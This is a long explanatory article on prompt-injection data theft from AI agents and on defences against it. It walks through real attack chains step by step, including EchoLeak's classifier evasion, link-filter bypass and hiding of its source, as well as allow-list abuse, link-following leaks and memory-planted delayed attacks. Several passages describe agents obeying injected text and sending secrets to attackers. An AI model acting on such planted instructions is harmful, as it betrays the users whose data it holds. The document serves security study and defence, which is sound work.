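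The data in this case was the contents of the private repositories. The server could reach them because it worked on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. A token restricted to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out that GitHub already offered such tokens.

Invariant considers such tokens too rigid. It proposes instead a rule, enforced by its own product, that blocks any call to a second repository in the same session. Either measure would have stopped this attack. The rule is more convenient for a developer who works on several projects, but it compares the repositories named in successive calls, so a search across the whole account would probably need a separate rule. The server's code had no bug, so GitHub could not have solved the problem by patching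 it.

### Supabase: from a support ticket to the database

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) recounts an attack that researchers at General Analysis described in July 2025. The attack targeted an application that stores customers' support messages in a database from Supabase, which provides databases for application developers. The database used row-level security, meaning that its rules control which rows each user can read or change.

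According to the security company Pomerium, customers could only create their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. The developer's agent, Cursor, connected under a role called service_role, which the row-level rules do not restrict. Cursor therefore had far more access than the support staff who read the same tickets.

The attacker's ticket told the agent to read a table of integration tokens and copy the contents into the ticket as a new message. If the developer asked Cursor for the latest tickets, the agent could follow these instructions, and the attacker would find the tokens in the reply to his ticket.

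Here the data was the table of tokens, and the agent had the service_role permission with write access. Supabase's read-only mode would have prevented the theft, because the agent could not have written the reply. Restricting the server to one project, which Supabase also recommends, would not have helped if the tickets and tokens were in the same project. A role with access only to the support tables would have protected the tokens even if it could write.

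Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and that the server does not "bypass" row-level security but may run with higher privileges. Either way, the attacker gets rows that row-level security would have blocked. Supabase acknowledged that wrapping query results in warnings to the model and trying classifiers had reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of real customers). The server's current instructions recommend read-only mode, but a user has to set it in the server's address. Unless the user also specifies a project there, the server can reach every project in the organisation.

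### Tools that are acceptable alone

GitHub's and Supabase's servers each supplied all three capabilities. More often, the user assembles all three from separate tools that would each pass a security review. Snyk Labs labels tools as untrusted content, private data or public sink (a tool that can send data out). The table applies those labels to four ordinary tools.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
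|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page | no | yes | yes |
| Read local files | yes | no | no |
| Read the inbox | yes | yes | no |
| Send email | no | no | yes |

No single tool has all three parts of the trifecta, but three of the six possible pairs do: the web fetcher with the file reader, the web fetcher with the inbox, and the inbox with the email sender. Every set of three tools contains at least one of these pairs. A user who has only the file reader and the email sender is safe from this kind of theft, but adding either of the other two tools completes the trifecta.

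The marks also depend on how people use the tools. If Nadia saves a stranger's PDF in the folder that the file reader covers, the file reader gets a "yes" for untrusted content, and it forms a fourth dangerous pair with the email sender.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) takes its main example from a report by Snyk Labs on two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to plain text. A hostile page gets the agent to read a local file with the second server and send it out over the network. Each call looks valid by itself, so a log of individual calls wouldn't reveal the theft.

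In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how common the three capabilities are. They collected 1,360 MCP servers offering 12,230 tools, used a language model and human reviewers to label what each tool could do, and ran the tools to confirm the labels. They found at least one of the capabilities in 370 servers (27.2 per cent), but all three in only two. The count of two is probably too low, since about 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts that were hard to get, and others didn't run reliably.

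Reviewing one server at a time would therefore flag almost nothing, yet users can easily combine servers that together have all three capabilities. By the researchers' counts, a user who picked five of these servers at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all three, and a user who picked ten would have about a 21 per cent chance. Real users don't pick at random, and someone who wants an office assistant will deliberately choose mail, files and the web.

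Zhao and colleagues then tested ten chains of three tools in Cursor, with automatic execution turned on. Nine chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, though the attack succeeded in only 36 of the 100 trials overall. The one chain that never leaked combined a web crawler, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a record collection, and the researchers suggest that the model had no natural reason to use those tools together. Success also depended heavily on the model. When one chain was tested across seven models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while attacks on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at least 40% of the time in every set-up.

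A hostile supplier can exploit the same combinations without holding private data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a malicious server that has no access to files or email, but whose tool descriptions lead the model to change how it uses a trusted email server. The paper concludes that developers should isolate capabilities and data flows as well as servers.

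### Finding the combinations automatically

A person can easily check a table of four tools by eye, but this is impractical for 90. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes toxic flow analysis, a method that Invariant Labs developed. A scanner reads the agent's configuration, lists its tools and records how far each tool's content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. The scanner then builds a graph of the orders in which the agent could call the tools, searches it for sequences that could end in data theft and scores them. Records of the agent's past actions can supplement the configuration.

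The result depends on how accurately the tools are labelled. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the language model that labelled tools from their descriptions found 98.0 per cent of the risky capabilities, but 14.5 per cent of the capabilities it reported weren't there. Of the 5,666 tools that looked risky before testing, only 1,062 proved risky when the researchers ran them. Analysis can also miss risks. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code revealed nothing about the seven written in JavaScript, but running them in a sandbox exposed all seven.

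These scanners show that a theft is possible, as it is with most useful office assistants. They are most helpful when a new tool creates a dangerous combination that the user hadn't noticed and doesn't need. Proving that a set of tools is safe is harder. According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), proving that components remain secure when combined is an open theoretical challenge.

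### Agents that pass text to one another

Nadia might try to break up the trifecta with two assistants, one that reads the mail and another that can search the files and send email. This works only if the first can't pass text to the second. If it can, the first assistant may include the attacker's passage in a summary, or obey the passage and write the request itself. Either way, the second assistant receives untrusted content without opening an email. In the table, agents that exchange text count as one agent with all their tools.

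Restrictions often disappear when one agent hands work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment system accepts the instruction because the finance agent holds a valid credential and nothing the system receives shows that the user authorised only a summary.

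The receiving agent may not object, either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction, so an agent without a permission can ask one that has it. In OpenAI's message-board test, GPT-5.6 Sol often obeyed messages that appeared to come from other agents, which suggests that at least some models have this weakness. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that software should be able to trace every agent's authority back to a person's grant. The payment system could then check the grant, find that it covered only reading, and refuse the request.

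### What least privilege removes, and what it costs

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires.

Read-only mode is the easiest version to adopt. Supabase runs the agent's queries as a database user that cannot write and disables eleven other tools that make changes, so an attacker who persuades the model still cannot make it change anything through Supabase. This protects the data from deletion and stops the agent from leaking data by writing it to the database. But the agent can still read everything, and if Cursor also has a tool that fetches web pages, the trifecta is complete again. The user also loses the agent's help with any task that requires making changes through Supabase.

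A token issued for one task keeps the agent from reaching data outside that task. Someone has to predict what the task needs, and the agent will stop if the prediction is wrong. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the model must not set its own permissions, because an injection that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the permissions. Many servers can't limit access this finely. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the open internet and found that 380 lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access. Most of the servers had either a fixed token or no authentication.

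Restricting a session to one repository takes less effort but rules out work that spans projects, such as changing a shared library and the programs that use it. The restriction also applies only to repositories, so an agent confined to one private repository can still leak its contents if it has a web tool.

Finer rules can check the values in each call. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate compares them with the operator's preset list of permitted accounts and maximum amount. It blocked 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls that a language model produced over 40 rounds, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. He was testing his own software, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often it would obstruct real work. An early version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic.

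A list of permitted destinations doesn't limit what the agent sends to them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that debugs a program and emails a report to a teammate. An attacker's text in a log file gets the agent to include passwords in the report. The teammate is a permitted recipient, so a rule that checks only recipients would let the email through.

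Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The credentials can still be stolen, but a thief can't use them to reach the live service and can spend only up to the limit. The developer has to maintain a second environment and fill it with invented or anonymised data, since a straight copy of the live database would contain the same secrets. Supabase says that many people who build applications alone with AI tools have no second environment.

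Least privilege helps Nadia less than it helps a programmer. A programmer can give an agent a token that covers a public repository but not a private one, whereas Nadia can't use a token to separate the attacker's email from her clients' messages in the same inbox. Limiting the assistant to the last day's mail would reduce what she could lose, but to protect that day's mail too, she would have to limit where the assistant can send it.

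## How data leaves, and what closing outbound channels achieves

Limiting where Nadia's assistant can send what it reads requires finding every outbound channel, including those not designed to send data. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a request for an image carried the stolen data out.

### EchoLeak from start to finish

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can send them an email that it may then read. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security firm, found that a single email could steal data through Copilot and reported this to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click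 AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account of the attack.

The email first had to get past a classifier Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections. The researchers phrased the email's instructions as if they were for the employee, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Requests from one person to another are common in business email, so the classifier let it through. Ravia adds that good training data on real injections is scarce.

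Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Such search systems often convert each piece of text into a vector and return the pieces whose vectors are closest to the question's. A short email has only one vector, and few questions come close to it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that the system would split into pieces. Each piece began with a subject that employees ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. Ravia says Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. Copilot apparently had no defence at this stage, since it put outside email and internal files into the same context.

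The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Copilot's access control worked as designed, letting the model read only what the employee could read, but this didn't help because the employee was entitled to all of the data. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation gets the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. Willison doubts that it needs a new name, since he considers it the original flaw behind every prompt injection.

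Copilot couldn't send email, so the researchers got the data out by having it write a link to their server in its answer, with the data in the address. Copilot filtered external links out of its answers, but only those written in the usual form in Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for formatting. Markdown also allows the address to be placed separately, below the text, and the filter missed links written that way. This was already enough to steal the data if the employee clicked the link.

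An image doesn't need a click, because the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. The filter missed the second notation for images too, but the content security policy on Copilot's web page blocked the request. The policy lists the domains from which the browser may load content for that page, and the researchers' server wasn't among them.

The list had about 30 entries, some of which covered every site under a Microsoft domain. The researchers searched these domains for a service that would fetch an outside address. They found one at SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, at Microsoft Teams, required no action by the employee. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address with the data in it.

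Copilot normally cites its sources, and a citation might have led the employee to the email. The email therefore included a request not to mention it, with compliance given as the reason, and Copilot did not cite it.

Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers. The attack is called zero-click, although the employee has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time. A current model might well ignore the email's instructions, but it would not have fixed the link filter, the content security policy or the Teams service, which were ordinary software.

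In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) expect that a strict content security policy, a list of permitted addresses, or a proxy that loads only images with a valid signature would have prevented the theft. They expect that labelling outside text or scanning outgoing data for personal details would have failed. They ran no experiments and reasoned from public accounts. Their table of defences marks internal-only retrieval as failing against the theft, but they write in the text that the attack would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is right, because an email that never enters the context can't instruct the model. But Copilot would then miss outside mail that the employee wanted it to use.

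### Images and links in answers

EchoLeak was an elaborate version of an attack that had already worked on many chatbots. A web address can be thousands of characters long, so a single image request can carry a password, a customer list or a page of source code.

Willison describes a simpler case from May 2025. Omer Mayraz hid instructions in the source code of a public project on GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. If a user asked GitLab's Duo chatbot to analyse the project, Duo read a private proposed change and put its encoded contents in the address of an image. GitLab filtered harmful formatting out of Duo's answers, but Mayraz found that some could get past the filter because Duo displayed each answer as the model wrote it. GitLab then restricted links and images to trusted domains.

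In November 2025 a researcher reported that Google's Antigravity could leak data through images, and Google classed this as intended behaviour. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, June 2026) described another way to steal data from Antigravity. The attacker put instructions in the title of a web page, disguised as a corrupted log from an automated build followed by a recovery procedure. Antigravity could read secrets through the terminal, open any web page and display images in the chat, which gave the attack all three parts of the trifecta.

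This channel is among the easiest to close. An application can refuse to load images from outside its own servers, and most users of a coding tool would hardly notice.

### Page requests and searches

An agent that can open web pages can leak data without loading an image. In Zenity's attack on Cursor, the support ticket told the agent to check a web page and include the "apple", the ticket's word for a login token, in the page's address. Opening the page would have sent the token to the attacker.

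An attacker doesn't see ordinary search queries, which go to a search engine, but a search tool that also accepts web addresses can send data to the attacker's site. Notion's search tool accepted both. In Abi Raghuram's attack, the agent read a list of clients and the revenue from each, joined the entries into one string, added it to an address on the attacker's site and gave that address to the search tool. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses. He also pointed out that Notion can connect to GitHub, Gmail and Jira, any of which might provide another way for data to leave, and that Notion leaves the decision to connect them to users who are unlikely to understand the threat.

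### The user's own inbox

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could leak data even though the recipient was already entitled to see it, because they could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email sent requests to those sites. An attacker who had injected instructions could therefore have the agent put data in an image's address, so that the data was sent out when the user opened the email.

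OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, made the theft worse because it can create download links that work without a login. As Willison explained in May 2026, an attacker who obtained such a link could download the file. The image address only had to contain the link, so the size of the file didn't matter.

The request that leaked the data came from the user's mail program, possibly hours after the agent had finished. A firewall around the agent would have recorded only the agent's message to the user. Microsoft could close this route by blocking external images in the agent's messages, or by requiring approval for every message, which would be less convenient.

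### Writes that an outsider can read

In the GitHub and Supabase attacks, the agent wrote the stolen data to a place the attacker could already read. Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian, which makes Jira, in June 2025. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions, an employee asks an agent to handle it, and the agent posts internal data in a reply on the ticket.

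The agent contacts only Atlassian, which it needs for its job, so blocking unknown domains doesn't help. Whether data leaks depends on who can read the reply. Willison recommends that a person confirm any reply that an outsider might see.

In August 2025, Salesforce's Agentforce agents began to require confirmation before taking certain actions, as a precaution against prompt injection. The actions listed in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* include adding a comment to a customer's case, creating a case and resetting a password. Salesforce warned customers that the agents would ask for confirmation more often.

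### Permitted domains that accept an attacker's data

Many developers restrict an agent to an allow-list, a fixed list of permitted destinations, and block everything else. The list usually consists of domains, because developers assume that data sent to a trusted company's domain stays with that company. This assumption failed in EchoLeak, where a Microsoft service passed requests on to outsiders, and it has since failed in other ways.

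**Salesforce ForcedLeak (September 2025).** Sasi Levi and Noma Security used Salesforce's form for prospective customers to instruct the agent to retrieve the email addresses of a client's sales leads and produce an image whose URL contained them. Salesforce's content security policy blocked images from untrusted domains, but one of the permitted domains had expired. The researchers registered it and received the leads' details in their server logs.

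Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the policy. According to The Hacker News (2025), it also began blocking its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of "Trusted URLs". The change took effect on 8 September, and TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that each client's administrators had to add every outside domain their agents used or risk disruption. This is an improvement because the check now covers links as well as images. But each client now maintains its own list, and the domains on it can also expire.

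**Google Antigravity (November 2025).** In the attack with one-pixel type, Antigravity's browser tool could visit only domains on an allow-list. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* explains that the default list included a public site for testing software, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. The agent put the stolen keys and code in such an address and opened it, so the attacker could read them through the site's normal logging.

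The attack required the user to turn on the browser tool, though PromptArmor found three other leaks that didn't require it. The recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask a person to review its actions. Google responded with a warning, shown when users first open Antigravity, that data might leak. Willison noted that Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix. Removing the logging site from the list would have fixed this leak, but the image route that Odson and Morris used didn't depend on it.

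**Superhuman (January 2026).** Superhuman, an email application, allowed images from the domain that hosts Google's online documents. Google Forms uses the same domain and stores data sent in a URL, so an attacker could create a form and have the agent submit data to it by loading that URL as an image. Willison reports that Superhuman treated the flaw as a high priority and fixed it. Google still owned the domain, so checking the list of allowed domains for expired entries would not have revealed the problem.

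**Claude Cowork (January 2026).** Anthropic's agent for office work runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with restricted network access. The restrictions allowed connections to Anthropic's service for developers, which includes file storage. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how an attacker could use that service to steal a file. The user uploaded a Word document that posed as instructions for analysing property files. It also contained the attacker's text in tiny white type, including a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Without requiring the user's approval at any step, Cowork used the key to upload a loan estimate to that account, where the attacker could open it.

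PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a different injection got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in the same way. Johann Rehberger had found the flaw before Cowork existed and described it in *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red in October 2025. According to his account, Anthropic first closed his report and later confirmed that it should not have. The flaw was still there when Cowork came out, and PromptArmor published its attack two days later.

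Anthropic later put a proxy inside the virtual machine. InfoQ (2026) reports that the proxy accepts only the token issued for that machine's session, so an upload with the attacker's key fails even to a permitted domain. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, which might otherwise have served as a relay, as Teams did in EchoLeak. InfoQ concludes that allowing an agent to reach a domain also allows it to use every function there.

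For each domain on an allow-list, someone has to check whether an outsider could buy it, open an account on it or use one of its services to forward a request. A small company that lists only its own server might manage this, but one that lists all of Google's or Microsoft's domains can't, because they host hundreds of services and new ones appear without notice.

The list must also cover all of the agent's traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its network controls. Anthropic documents this, but a user who has restricted the network could easily miss it.

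### A fetch tool that cannot write its own addresses

Stealing data through a web address usually requires the model to build an address that contains the data. Anthropic therefore designed the web fetch tool it released for Claude in September 2025 so that the tool could not open addresses Claude had composed. It could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those the user had typed or a web search had returned.

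Suppose an attacker tells Claude to add the name of the user's employer to the end of a web address and visit it. The harness blocks the request because the complete address has never appeared in the conversation. This check only compares strings, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the attacker was.

Willison liked the idea but found a weakness in the version for developers. The tool trusted addresses in the user's messages, but many applications paste emails or documents into those messages, so it could trust an address supplied by an attacker. A stricter option let developers limit the tool to named domains, which would work if an attacker couldn't use any of those domains to collect data.

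The rule also allowed addresses from pages that the tool had already fetched. This makes browsing much more useful, because Claude can follow a link from a contents page to a chapter. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that following such links could also leak data. His site told Claude that it had to log in by finding the user's profile in an alphabetical directory. The first page had a link for each letter, and each link led to another page with links for the next letter. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links, and the site's log recorded the pages it requested.

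The attacker wrote all of these addresses in advance, or had his server generate them as Claude went along, and the private data determined which one Claude opened.

Information theory gives the amount that each request can reveal. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. For 26 links:

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

Seven choices, each revealing one of 26 letters, carry about 33 bits and can distinguish 26⁷, or roughly eight billion, strings. Letters in real names aren't equally likely, so each one usually reveals somewhat less than 4.7 bits, but the attacker still gets the whole name.

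The attacker can extract data in fewer requests by putting more links on each page. A page with a link for every pair of letters has 676 links, and each choice reveals 9.4 bits, so half as many choices are needed as with one link per letter. After the first page, extracting a random 20-character password made of uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits would take 20 requests with one link per character. It would take ten with one link per pair of characters, but each page would need 3,844 links.

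A limit on the number of fetches, which Anthropic lets developers set, therefore reduces the leak without stopping it. With a limit of five, the first fetch only opens the directory, and the other four reveal four letters with Paul's original design or eight with pairs of letters. That limit would protect a long document fairly well, but not a short name or a four-digit code.

Anthropic said it had already found the flaw internally, and paid Paul no reward. It fixed the flaw by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Claude can still open addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. If an attacker got several of his pages into the search results, Claude's choice between them could still reveal some information (three bits for a choice among eight), but this would be much harder than putting links on his own site. Users lose some convenience, since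 Claude can no longer move from page to page by itself.

### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, a broader restriction for ChatGPT. By early June it was rolling the mode out to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small business accounts. OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, says the mode is meant to stop the last stage of a data theft by limiting outbound network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker.

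The help page also says that Lockdown Mode "does not prevent prompt injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes", such as an uploaded file or cached web content (stored copies of web pages). An injection can still affect what ChatGPT does and how accurate its answer is. If Nadia uploaded three builders' quotes in Lockdown Mode, hidden text in one could still lead ChatGPT to recommend that builder, but ChatGPT should not be able to send him the other two quotes.

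Cached pages let an agent keep some web access without opening an outbound channel. When ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI has stored, no request reaches the original site, so the attacker has no log from which to recover the data. Paul's directory of letters would be useless for the same reason. The user would presumably lose access to very recent pages and to features that must contact an outside service.

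Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged that users lose some functionality in the mode and said it was not for everyone. He recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. Willison approved of the design because its restrictions are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against a determined attacker.

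Lockdown Mode should therefore do more for a journalist with confidential sources than for someone whose main worry is bad advice. Users have to turn it on, so it may do little for people at risk who have never heard of it.

### Is this the easiest capability to remove?

Willison argues that external communication is generally the easiest of the three capabilities to cut, because users lose the least. For example, an assistant that can't load images from strangers' websites is nearly as useful as before. Untrusted content is much harder to keep out. When Zenity reported its attack on Cursor, Cursor's maker advised users to connect only to tools that access trusted content. Willison considered this advice difficult to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text to the model.

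Closing outbound channels also makes sense from an engineering standpoint, because ordinary software can block a network request every time, whereas a model can't be relied on to resist every injection. Anthropic makes a similar argument for containment, its term for limiting what an agent can do. It argues that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss an attack, and says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment. But it also says that many of its most surprising security failures have been in containment.

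The cases above suggest that external communication may be the easiest capability to reduce but still hard to remove. Each repair closed a channel completely, without needing a model that could recognise an injection. But each came after somebody had found a channel that the vendor had missed or left open, and a developer can't prove that no others remain.

Research by Elad Meged of Novee Security, made public in July 2026, complicates the argument further. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he tested automated workflows in which an agent responds to proposed code changes without a person checking each step. He attacked repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the configurations those companies supply or recommend.

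An outsider submits a proposed change with a bug report in its description. The agent reads the report and tries to run shell commands from it. The harness approves the commands because they only read data and so look safe. By default, the workflow then posts their output on the public discussion page, where anyone, including the attacker, can read any secret it contains.

Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets in this test. Anthropic fixed it and paid Meged a reward, he found another way through, and the cycle repeated over several rounds. Meged says that the fixes were sound, but that he could tell from each one where Anthropic had moved the boundary, and so where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets with "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". A firewall would have had no hostile destination to block, and the agent did not need to call a write tool,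 because publishing was part of the workflow.

Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set, and Google's advisory gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could leave files in a shared workspace that the next stage treated as trusted. Help Net Security reports stolen secrets only in the Anthropic case, so the other two are weaker evidence about how data leaves. In Meged's view, all three harnesses make the same mistake of classifying something as safe early on and never checking at later stages whether it still is.

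These findings fit Willison's definition, because a public discussion page is a way to communicate externally. But they count against the claim that this capability is generally the easiest to remove. A code reviewer has to publish its comments to be useful. The operator could scan the comments for anything that looks like a key, but an attacker might ask for the key in reverse or with spaces between the characters.

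Removing the private data is probably easier here. The code in a public repository is already open, so the secrets worth stealing are mostly the workflow's credentials. The operator can run the agent's commands in an environment without credentials and give a separate program permission to post comments. The harness still needs a key to call the model, but it can keep that key where the agent's commands can't read it. An injected command could then print everything it can read without revealing anything valuable.

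Willison now puts more weight on limiting access. In August 2026, after remarking on how good the latest models are at finding ways through firewalls, he said he wanted a productive way to run agents without data or tools that could cause harm. This suits programmers, who can often give an agent invented data. Nadia's assistant needs her real mail, so restricting outbound channels is still the better place for her to start. If the assistant only summarises messages for her, the harness can show the summary as plain text with no images or links, and nobody else will receive it. If she also wants it to answer her clients, she has to let it send text to people outside the practice.

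## How persistent memory lets a planted instruction wait

Nadia's assistant would be more useful if it remembered which clients want their drawings as PDFs and who approves invoices. But an assistant that saves what it learns may also save something an attacker wrote, and act on it weeks later.

### What an agent stores

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. An agent's persistent memory is text that the harness saves and later puts back into the context.

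| Store | Who usually writes it | How it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Profile or instruction file | The user, sometimes the agent | The harness loads it in every session |
| Notes | The agent | The harness loads them, or the agent searches for them |
| Session summary | A language model, when the session ends | The harness loads it in later sessions |
| Vector store | The harness | A search returns the pieces closest to the question |
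| Saved skill | A supplier, the user or the agent | The agent loads it for a task that seems to need it |
| Scheduled job | The agent, usually at the user's request | A timer starts it |

An attacker can rarely write to these stores himself, so he needs one of the usual writers to do it for him.

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user writes standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every session, though it loads at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes. Both influence the model, but nothing forces it to follow them.

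Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, can save memories automatically. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* explains that a language model summarises each session when it ends, and the harness adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

Skills and scheduled jobs count as memory because they carry instructions from one session to another. A scheduled job can run without the user present. According to Terra Security, OpenClaw's harness regularly reads a file called HEARTBEAT.md and runs the tasks listed there as if the user had typed them.

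### Memory that always returns and memory that a search must find

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, compare prompt injections with conventional malware and distinguish two ways an attacker's text can persist. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text sits in a collection that the application searches, such as a mailbox or a calendar, and returns only when a query matches it, which may never happen. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text sits in long-term memory that the application adds to every conversation, so it is certain to return, although the model may still ignore it.

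Brodt and colleagues classified 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Nine involved retrieval-dependent persistence, including EchoLeak, in which an email stayed in a mailbox until a matching question retrieved it. Six involved retrieval-independent persistence.

A mailbox isn't quite the agent's memory, since the agent didn't put the email there. The email also keeps its sender's name, which software could use to treat the email as untrusted. A note that the agent wrote after reading the email may not include that name.

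Some products have both forms, and text can move between them. OpenClaw keeps durable facts in a file called MEMORY.md, which is loaded at the start of a session, and writes detailed notes to a separate file each day. The agent can search the daily notes, but the harness doesn't add them to every prompt. A background process called dreaming copies useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md. An attacker's sentence could therefore move from a daily note into MEMORY.md without the attacker doing anything more, and the agent would then see it at the start of a session without having to search for it.

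Other stores fall in between. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a test workspace for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in which the harness automatically loaded one instruction file. That file contained an instruction to read several others, which entered the context only if the agent read them. Size limits can also keep stored text out of the context. Claude Code won't load a line near the end of a very long notes file, and OpenClaw shortens the copy of MEMORY.md it loads if the file grows too big.

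### The four stages of a delayed attack

A delayed attack is a prompt injection that reaches persistent memory in one session and takes effect in a later one. It has four stages: an attacker plants an instruction, the agent stores it in memory, the instruction later returns to the agent's context, and the agent acts on it.

The attacker plants the text by getting it into a session through any route that ordinary injections use. The agent doesn't need to do anything visibly wrong in that session.

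The text must then be saved to memory. The agent may decide that it is worth remembering, or a summariser may include it automatically. Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to use outside text to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their memory files, though attacks could succeed if the instructions were already in the files. An attacker can avoid that difficulty if the user copies a ready-made instruction file from a public repository, as many programmers do.

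Storage can also make the text more persuasive. An email might claim that the practice copies its proposals to a certain address. A summary may shorten this to "copy proposals to [address]", which looks like a decision Nadia made.

The harness later puts the stored text back into the context, where its position may give it more authority than it had originally. For example, a Bedrock agent receives a web page as a tool result, but the stored summary of that page later becomes part of its system instructions.

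The last stage works like any other injection. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists three possible triggers for the action: an innocent request from the user, the agent's own continuing work, or an outside event such as a timer. Failure at any stage stops the attack, so a researcher who counts only completed thefts can't tell which stage failed. *MemHarmBench* (2026) therefore traces exposure, storage and later use separately.

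### Day 1 and day 20

Suppose Nadia's assistant keeps notes that the harness loads in every session. An attacker sends a contractor a message about access to a building site, and the contractor forwards it to Nadia.

| Day | What happens | What the context holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nadia pastes the message into a new session and asks what it is about. The assistant tells her, and saves a note that the practice copies finished fee proposals to an archive address. | The attacker's message, but no private files |
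| 2–19 | The harness loads the note every day. Nadia sends no fee proposals, so nothing happens. On day 9 she deletes the message. | The note and whatever Nadia is working on |
| 20 | Nadia asks for a fee proposal for a new client. The assistant reads the practice's files, emails the proposal to the client and sends a copy to the attacker. | The note and the private files, but not the attacker's message |

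Nadia's request on day 20 is unrelated to building site access, and the contractor's message no longer exists. If she discovers the extra copy, searching her mail won't explain it.

Suppose also that a monitor examines each session separately and raises an alarm if the assistant has read outside text, read private data and sent something out. It raises no alarm on Day 1, because the assistant read no private files and sent nothing. It raises none on Day 20 either if it doesn't count the assistant's own notes as outside text. The theft needed both sessions, but the attacker's original text and the stolen data never appeared in the same one.

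Checking which tools Nadia's assistant has, as toxic flow analysis does, would still identify the danger on either day, because the assistant has all three capabilities on both days. The monitor fails because it checks only which capabilities each session used. It could instead treat sessions that share memory as one session, just as agents that exchange text count as one agent. But after a few weeks nearly every session would contain something derived from an outsider's text, and Nadia would probably start ignoring the alarms.

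The attack would be less certain to work if the assistant had to search for its notes. A note about fee proposals would probably turn up when Nadia asked for a fee proposal, but a note about site access might not. The attacker would have to guess which requests she makes often, much as the researchers did when they filled the EchoLeak email with common workplace subjects.

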